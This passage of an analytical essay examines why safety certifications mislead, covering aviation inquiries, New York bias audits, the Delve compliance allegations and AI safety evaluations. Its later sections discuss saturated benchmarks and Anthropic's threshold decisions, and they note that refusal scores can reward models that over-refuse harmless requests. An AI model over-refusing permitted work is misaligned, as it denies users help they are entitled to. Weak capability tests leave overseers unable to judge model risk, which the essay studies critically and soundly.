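But one of the committee's inferences goes too far. Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with the regulations, and the committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were "clear evidence" of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. Aviation rules tolerate a tiny risk, so a single crash of a compliant aircraft would prove little. Two crashes from the same fault, within 22 months of the MAX's first passenger flights, are overwhelming evidence that this aircraft was far more dangerous than the rules intended, but to judge the whole system, the committee would also have needed to look at how the FAA had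 certified aircraft that didn't crash.

### The organisations that are missing

The same objection applies to all four cases. They are famous because they ended badly, and they are included here because the paperwork had looked fine beforehand. Since public inquiries are not held into refineries that have had no accident, similar organisations with equally poor safety files but no accident are missing.

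Suppose some of 1,000 organisations have a "hollow" safety file, one that nobody used to look for dangers. Ten organisations have a serious accident, and inquiries find hollow files at six of the ten. The numbers are invented, and two different situations would produce this result.

| | Hollow files are common and harmless | Hollow files are rare and dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents with a hollow file | 6 | 6 |
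| Accidents with a careful file | 4 | 4 |
| No accident, hollow file | 594 | 94 |
| No accident, careful file | 396 | 896 |
| Accident rate with a hollow file | 1% | 6% |
| Accident rate with a careful file | 1% | 0.4% |

Organisations with hollow files have the same accident rate as other organisations in the first situation, but a rate more than 13 times higher in the second. Someone who reads only the ten inquiry reports can't tell which situation is real, because the two differ only in the organisations that had no accident.

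The Texas City panel is a partial exception, because it examined all five of BP's US refineries. It found "material deficiencies" at every one, according to the CSB. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were common within BP, but since all five refineries had them, they can't by themselves explain why the explosion happened in Texas City. Five refineries under the same management are also a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

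### Warnings that look clearer afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. It affects inquiries because investigators start from the accident and work backwards. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave's report treats this as a missed "wake up call". It may have been one, but old aircraft have many faults, and most don't cause an accident. Judging whether this one stood out in 2004 would require comparing it with the fleet's other faults that year.

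The leader of the ministry's Nimrod team told the inquest that his team had graded the risk of an explosion "improbable" and should have graded it higher, Army Technology reported. The accident is evidence that the grade was wrong, though not proof, because improbable things sometimes happen. If "improbable" meant a 1% chance over the aircraft's remaining life, and the alternative was a 20% chance, the accident multiplies the odds of the alternative relative to the official grade by 20.

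Records from before an accident are much less vulnerable to hindsight bias. BAE had left H73 open in 2004, and QinetiQ had signed without reading the reports. Both would have been failures even if the aircraft had reached retirement safely. In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated in writing that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later. People can argue about whether that decision was reasonable, but the FAA made its forecast without hindsight about the second crash.

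### What a few cases can establish

Some safety researchers would set accident cases aside almost entirely and observe ordinary work instead. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) calls accidents "the most interesting and least useful objects of investigation". Accidents are rare and complicated, so each one fits too many explanations to settle a dispute between theories.

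Individual cases can't show how common a failure is, but a single well-documented one can refute a general claim. The QinetiQ case, for example, refutes the belief that an independent adviser's signature proves that the adviser has examined the work. Cases also show how a process fails, step by step, which a failure rate can't do. An organisation that knows how the 737 MAX's approval fell behind its design can ask whether its own approvals cover the current version of its product, without knowing how common the problem is.

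The Nimrod's problems were not peculiar to BAE or the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave points out that an earlier inquiry, into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had heard very similar complaints about railway safety cases. Outside consultants wrote the safety cases, operators wanted them mainly for compliance, and auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice. But this evidence also comes from an accident inquiry, so it has the same selection problem.

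It is harder to show that a safety process was worse than having none. The Nimrod had flown for decades without a safety case and would probably have kept flying without one. Its safety case was a missed chance to find the fault, but there is less reason to think it added to the danger. The 737 MAX shows a more direct link between reassurance and exposure to harm, because it couldn't legally have carried passengers without the FAA's approval. KiK describes a similar link when it attributes its orders to the audits, but a company defending itself has a motive to emphasise them.

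Researchers have done little to fill the gap with comparisons. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases, and Rae and colleagues describe "a near-total absence of evaluation" in twenty years of academic writing about them. Critics don't have good data either. Leveson has written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement" and singles it out for scrutiny. Offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case, so a difference between industries is very weak evidence of the safety case's effect.

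A regulator could measure how common hollow safety cases are without waiting for accidents. It could randomly sample safety cases from organisations with clean records and check how many hazards remained open, whether each one described the current design, and whether the people who signed it had read it. To find out whether those faults matter, it would have to follow the organisations for years and compare their accidents, or near misses if accidents were too rare.

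## Bias audits and security certificates for AI products

New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, so outsiders can examine the audits without waiting for an accident. Researchers and state officials have since re-examined many of them. Security reports on AI companies are harder to study because vendors usually show them only to customers, but in 2026 an anonymous critic accused one supplier of faking them on a large scale.

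### What New York City requires

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

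*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), defines the selection rate as the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. It defines the impact ratio as that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In this invented example, the women's selection rate is 0.42 and the most selected group's is 0.50, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

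| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Moved forward by the tool | 50 | 42 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination in effect, intended or not. Local Law 144 does not adopt that rule or set any other pass mark. An employer whose audit found a ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination law would still apply. A reader therefore has to look at the ratios, because the statement that a tool "has had a bias audit" is no evidence that the tool is fair.

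Some early news coverage, however, described the law as making companies prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

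Most audits had gaps in their data. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported missing information of this kind. Some had more applicants with unknown demographics than known ones. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have unknown demographics, the group's true selection rate lies between

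*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. Suppose 20 more people in the example above had not stated their sex. The women's selection rate could then be as low as 42/120, or 35%, and their impact ratio as low as 0.70. The ratio could also be as high as 1.03.

On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants will rarely all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. (In the example, if ten of the 20 unknown applicants are women and the tool rejected all ten, the ratio is 0.76.) The 28% figure is more useful, but it still counts ratios that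 *could* be below 0.8, and nobody knows how many are.

Small groups cause a separate problem that the bounds don't capture. Suppose a tool selects half of the largest group, and an auditor wants to know whether it selects a smaller group at the same rate or at only 35%, a true ratio of 0.70. With 20 applicants in the smaller group, the unfair tool would still show a ratio of 0.8 or more about 40% of the time, compared with 87% for a fair one. A ratio that high therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.46, which lowers a 50% prior probability that the tool is unfair only to 32%. With 200 applicants, it would lower the same prior to about 7%. The fair tool would also show a ratio below 0.8 in 13% of the smaller samples, so low ratios for small groups are weak evidence too. The law lets auditors leave out the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the results often omit Native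 American and Pacific Islander applicants for this reason.

About 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when an employer doesn't have enough real data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every large group an impact ratio close to 1, however biased the tool is, so that result is no evidence about the tool. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

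Even an audit based on real applicants may include few or none from the employer that posts it, because the rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical figures in several employers' reports. They concluded that the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, probably drew on the same analyses. This may be legal, but a job seeker who read two of these reports would reasonably take them for two separate checks, when the second may have added nothing.

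For tools that score applicants, the audit measures how often members of each group score above the median, which may be far from the cut-off an employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

Some auditors and vendors drew much stronger conclusions than the data could support. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

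### Employers that published nothing

Most employers have posted no audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The about 95% of employers without an audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a human conclusion. If two employers use the same software, the law may require an audit only from the one that gives its scores more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. An employer without an audit may have no such tool, may have judged that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues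 call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with bad results might prefer to risk the fine, or might give the tool slightly less weight in its decisions so that the law no longer applies. Wright and colleagues suggest that this freedom to avoid publishing may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. If so, the published audits make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

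Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the ratios in Wright's sample were above 0.8, while their own finding is that about half of audits (53%) contain a ratio below 0.8. These figures can be reconciled because one audit reports many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 18 ratios would contain at least one low ratio about 52% of the time. Vendors and critics could therefore quote very different figures, and both would be truthful.

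The law may still have had some effect on employers. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the rules. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software, and the law does not require bias audits of human recruiters.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff went through the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They concerned the quality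 of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. (Both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

Like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial, the Comptroller's review was a second look at the same material. But the engineers in Gujarat established the truth, while the 17 violations the Comptroller's staff found were only "potential". If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city missed 94% of them. If only six were real, including that one, it missed five. Either way, the city's review was poor evidence that a company's audit met the law.

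The department also relied heavily on complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner told the city council that it had not received a significant number of them (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Applicants may also not know that software rejected them, or that the law covered it. Given these obstacles, the department would have received few complaints whether or not employers were complying.

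The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. Mayuga had already testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the law. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included logging complaints properly, tracking whether employers renew their audits each year, and consulting the city's technology office. However, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some of them. Those refusals matter more than their number suggests because they leave the department without a good way to learn how many violations it misses.

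Other lawmakers have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, a rule that addresses the outcome directly, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law will require detailed notices but no bias audit when it takes effect in October 2027. It lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers will have a reason to run tests that can hold up when challenged in court.

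### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies buying AI software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report to help them judge whether it will keep their data safe. The report gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on the seller's security controls, such as who can access its systems and how it responds to incidents. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Sellers often also present a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

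According to Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, both documents are supposed to show that a company has strong policies that make security incidents less likely. Neither certifies that a product is free of malicious code or safe from future break-ins. They also don't assess an AI model's behaviour, so a chatbot company with an excellent SOC 2 report may still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

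### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sells software to help companies obtain these reports quickly. Two former MIT students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 a writer using the name DeepDelver published a post accusing Delve of fraud. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the writer was a former client.

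DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company Delve faked evidence, wrote conclusions for auditors who simply approved them, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they had fully complied. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* gives the most widely repeated detail, that 493 of 494 leaked reports were almost identical and shared a typo.

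Delve denies this. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the company said on 20 March that it does not carry out audits or issue reports, that independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. On 3 April the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and part of a smear campaign.

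The resemblance between the reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because honest auditors reuse standard wording, and a typing error in a template will appear in every report made from it. Matches in the parts that ought to differ, such as the descriptions of each company's systems or the faults the auditors found, would be much stronger evidence. If a competent auditor finds a reportable fault in just one company in 50, about ten of 494 honest reports should list faults, and the chance that none would is roughly 0.005%. Investigators with the reports could compare those parts without settling who DeepDelver is or how the files leaked.

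According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a report by the news site TechCrunch, Kaushik has since admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, and the company said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer customers free re-audits. That amounts to admitting that some of the auditors were not good enough, but not that anyone fabricated evidence. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory.

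The legal position is less clear. WeMoral says a class action followed, but it also treats DeepDelver's claims as proven, so it isn't reliable on either point. A lawsuit alone would not show that the allegations are true. Delve's customers may also face legal trouble, because regulators could hold them responsible for requirements they wrongly believed they had met. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) makes this point about flawed certificates in general, and The Tech notes that some of Delve's clients handle health data protected by US federal law.

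### The attack on LiteLLM

One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose free software connects applications to AI models and is used by millions of developers. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. On 24 March 2026, the same day Delve offered its free re-audits, attackers released versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole passwords and other credentials.

Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the attackers had hijacked the accounts of LiteLLM's maintainers, which let them bypass its normal release process and publish straight to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. Investigators suspected that the attack began with an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, version 1.82.8 appeared at 10:52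 UTC, security researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, and PyPI blocked all downloads at 13:38. The researchers noticed it only because a programming mistake in the malware crashed their machine, so a more careful attacker might have gone undetected for much longer.

Digital Today reported that many people linked the attack to the Delve allegations, and that LiteLLM dropped Delve within a week and said it would seek certification again through another company. The attack is only weak evidence about whether LiteLLM's certificates were sound. An honest audit examines controls over a past period, and companies with good controls still lose accounts to attackers, especially when the attackers get in through another organisation's software. Good account security should make such an attack less likely, so the incident is some evidence against LiteLLM's controls. If companies with poor controls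 suffered this kind of attack twice as often as companies with good ones (an invented ratio), the attack would raise a 50% prior probability that LiteLLM's controls were poor to 67%. It would be even weaker evidence that somebody had faked the audit, since an honest auditor can overlook poor controls.

### What applicants and buyers could learn

New York's published audits were mostly real calculations. Their main weaknesses are that they are narrow in scope, they often use incomplete data or data on another employer's applicants, and the city rarely checked them. A careful reader can still learn something from an audit that gives the number of applicants in each group and the number with missing data. If DeepDelver's account is right, a Delve customer's report gave no information about that company's security, because the conclusions did not depend on the company's actual controls.

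Fabricated reports would also make honest ones less informative to a buyer who can't tell them apart. Suppose half of companies are insecure, and honest auditors pass 90% of secure companies and 20% of insecure ones. A pass then lowers the probability that a company is insecure from 50% to 18%. If one company in ten, secure or not, uses an auditor who passes everybody, the probability falls only to 24%. If instead half of the insecure companies use such an auditor and none of the secure ones do, it falls only to 40%. Most of the damage in this example comes from letting companies choose their auditor, which New York's employers can also do.

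Buyers can partly protect themselves by asking for the full report instead of a badge on a website, looking up the firm that signed it, commissioning their own security test, or choosing another supplier. Job applicants have far fewer options. They see only a summary, if they can find one, and the law gives them no right to a human review if they object to the software. In surveys, certification labels made people more willing to trust an AI system, but nobody seems to have asked applicants in New York what they think a bias audit shows, so it is unclear how many the audits misled. Many applicants will never have seen an audit, because so few employers posted one.

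## When AI models outgrow their safety tests

A bias audit or a SOC 2 report can mislead because somebody did the work badly or skipped it. The tests that AI developers run on their own models can lose their value even when everyone does the work well, because the models improve until they score near the top. Developers lose different things to this saturation depending on whether the test measures a dangerous ability or good behaviour.

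### High scores for danger and high scores for safety

A low score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, is reassuring because a model that fails the easy parts of a job almost certainly can't do the whole job. Developers therefore choose a score below which they will rule the ability out. Once a model scores above it, they can no longer use the test to rule the ability out.

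A safety test can stop being reassuring while a model's score is still far below full marks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 0.483 on a virology test on which human experts average 0.221. Anthropic had set its threshold at the experts' average, so the result was no longer reassuring.

A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous either. In an invented example, 99% of models that could do a researcher's job score high on a set of short coding tasks, and only 5% of less capable models do. If someone thought a model had a 10% chance of being able to do the job, a high score would raise that to 69%. A year or two later, the tasks have become easy enough that 90% of the less capable models score high too. A high score now raises the 10% estimate only to 11%, so people have to base their estimate on other evidence.

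A high score on a safety test can reassure developers even when the test no longer distinguishes between models. If all recent models refuse at least 99% of a set of harmful requests, a developer can't use those requests to tell whether a new model is safer than the old one. Anthropic built several harder tests of Opus 4.6's safeguards because the older ones were nearing saturation. An old test may still be worth running, since a sudden drop from 99% to 90% would show that something had gone wrong in training.

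### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines 60 language model benchmarks, most of which measure general abilities such as coding and reasoning rather than safety. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score any model seems able to reach. If the scores cluster at a lower level, it calls this stagnation, because a better kind of model might still score clearly higher.

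To measure this, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is the amount of difference that chance alone would typically produce. If *R* is the result, the saturation index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the differences between the top five models' scores are within the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those were above 0.9. The index doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so it can't by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

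The count of 29 also depends on how the index counts questions. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 92%. The index is 0.86 if the 400 questions are counted as 20, which makes the test saturated, but only 0.05 if all 400 are counted. When the researchers tried the full count on their 60 benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more trustworthy than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

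Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. The trend with age wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. The 42.9% may matter more to someone choosing a safety test, because it suggests that a new benchmark has a good chance of becoming saturated within two years.

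Akhtar and colleagues found no evidence that benchmarks with secret questions last longer, though many people expect them to because models can't have seen the questions in training. Only four of their benchmarks were private, which is far too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks written by experts did hold up better than others of similar age, but expert writing may not extend a benchmark's life by much. One of their examples was ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles. Opus 4.6 has since scored 94% on the first version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the third.

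Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered a useful task. Mastery is a bad outcome, though, when the test measures knowledge of bomb-making.

### What a safety score measures

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked at safety benchmarks specifically. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They gave eight benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in all, to 192 models and analysed the answers with a method that exam boards use. It assumes that the chance of a safe answer is

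*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's overall standing on whatever the benchmark measures, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The information one answer provides about θ is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of answering safely, and it is greatest when *P* is 50%. An answer at 99% provides about 1/25 as much information as one at 50%, so if the questions are otherwise alike, 500 questions that a model answers safely 99% of the time provide about as much information about its standing as 20 questions that it answers safely half the time.

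The researchers found that about ten questions, chosen one at a time according to the model's earlier answers, were enough to reproduce the full score on several benchmarks. That could save developers a lot of money, but ten questions are far too few to find a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers. Kaur's calculations showed that even the 520 in AdvBench are too few.

They also asked whether the benchmarks measure one thing that could reasonably be called safety. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost completely unrelated.

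Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound alarming. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first two tests and zero on the third. A developer that publishes only a refusal score can therefore raise it by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and a score near 100% may partly reflect this over-refusal.

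*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) describes another way that safety scores can improve. It found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general ability, so a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Together, the two studies give readers good reason to ask what else changed when a safety score went up.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included some models about a thousand times larger than others. A benchmark that easily distinguishes a tiny model from a large one may be useless for comparing this year's best model with last year's, which is usually the comparison behind a release decision.

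### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

The release of Opus 4.6 is an example of a developer having to make a safety decision that its tests could no longer settle. Under the policy in force at the time, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". A model with that ability might speed up AI research so much that existing safety methods couldn't keep up.

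Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out, and Opus 4.6 exceeded the thresholds on most of them. In one test, the model had to make machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equal to 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved 427-fold with experimental supporting software, but less than half that with the standard software. Anthropic wrote in the system card that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the ability, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

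Its decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether better supporting software could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

| First answer | Staff |
| --- | --- |
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had reason to check their answers, because some of them had also said that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, which is hard to reconcile with replacing a researcher. It reported that each of the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16. But Anthropic didn't contact the other 11, and some of them might have changed their minds in the other direction.

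Even at face value, none out of 16 is weak evidence. If 17% of all technical staff held the opposite view, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

To its credit, Anthropic published the first answers as well as the final ones, and it relied little on the verdict. It still did what crossing the threshold would have required, which was to apply a particular security standard and write a report on the danger of the model pursuing its own goals.

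### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later reviewed the argument as it appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey.

The most serious problem was the set of answers staff could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. The question could not have shown that the chance was very low, because 16 people who all thought it was 40% would all have chosen the lowest answer.

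The survey's wording might also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs to the safety decision, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought the follow-up messages could have pushed staff toward lower-risk answers, although it saw no reason to suspect strong pressure from the summaries it received. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Based on its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubted that people can judge such things accurately.

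The argument also had a gap. Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could speed research up enormously while humans still choose the direction. If AI ran every experiment and analysed every result, most of the danger Anthropic described might already be present.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but METR published it without redactions in May 2026.

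### A true conclusion with weak support

The conclusion Anthropic published in February was probably right, but it was stronger than the published evidence could support, because the evidence that persuaded METR arrived after the release.

An example with invented numbers shows how different those two things can be. Suppose a reader starts by giving Opus 4.6 a 10% chance of being able to automate research. The survey was easy to satisfy, so suppose it would come out clean half the time if the model had the ability, and always if it didn't. The clean survey lowers the reader's estimate to about 5%, which few people would call very low. Suppose also that such an ability would have a 5% chance of going unnoticed through three months of public use. The absence of reports then lowers the estimate to about 0.3%, so nearly all the reassurance comes from a period when the model was already public.

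The outcome was good, and the experienced staff may well have known the model's limits better than they could prove. They commented specifically that it lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans. But a method that gives a clean result whether or not the ability is present will still give one when a later model has the ability. By then, everyone will trust the method more because its earlier verdicts were correct, as the Nimrod managers' verdicts had been for 30 years.

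Evidence from public use is available only after release, so waiting for it doesn't solve this. A developer can instead release the model to a few users first, or assume it has the ability until there is better evidence.

### From fixed thresholds to overall judgment

Anthropic's 2026 policy moved away from triggering a fixed set of safeguards whenever a model crossed a capability threshold. In its risk reports, the company now argues about the overall level of risk, considering the models' capabilities, how they tend to behave and what protections are in place. This helps when tests are saturated, because the decision no longer has to rest on a test that has stopped being informative. But an overall judgment is much harder for outsiders to check than a score against a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, calls Anthropic's threshold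 decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

Some thresholds remain in revised form. For AI research, one question is now whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development at Anthropic. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. He objects to Anthropic's decision that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold.

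A factor-of-two threshold is less objective than it sounds, because an estimate of 1.9 that might be 3 can't show whether the company is above or below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. As with Opus 4.6, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but doubted part of the reasoning behind it.

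### Moving the line for biological weapons

Anthropic has also changed some thresholds for biology. In one trial, experts used a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18. Fewer failures meant the model was more helpful and therefore more worrying. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. By the time of Opus 4.6, it had lowered that threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, who thought the lower figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

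| Model | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 |

None of the three models reached even the old threshold, so the change didn't affect any verdict. The reasoning behind it also makes sense, because a protocol with four fatal mistakes doesn't work. But Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old threshold, and a developer that relaxes a threshold as its models approach it should expect suspicion. Anthropic published both figures, so readers can apply either.

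A bigger problem with the trial is that the time allowed, shown in the last column, could by itself explain the order of the three models, since failures fell with every extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions differed. The 6.6 might reflect a shorter deadline rather than Opus 4.6 being less dangerous than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) updates the threshold for a model helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic presents the new wording as a clarification, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers it a higher bar because it narrows the question to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Both descriptions could be accurate if the old wording was ambiguous, since adopting its more permissive reading would clarify the threshold and also raise it for anyone who had read it more strictly. Anthropic could settle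 most of the disagreement by applying both wordings to all its recent models and reporting whether any verdict changes.

The new wording already matters in practice. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to stand in for scarce experts. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

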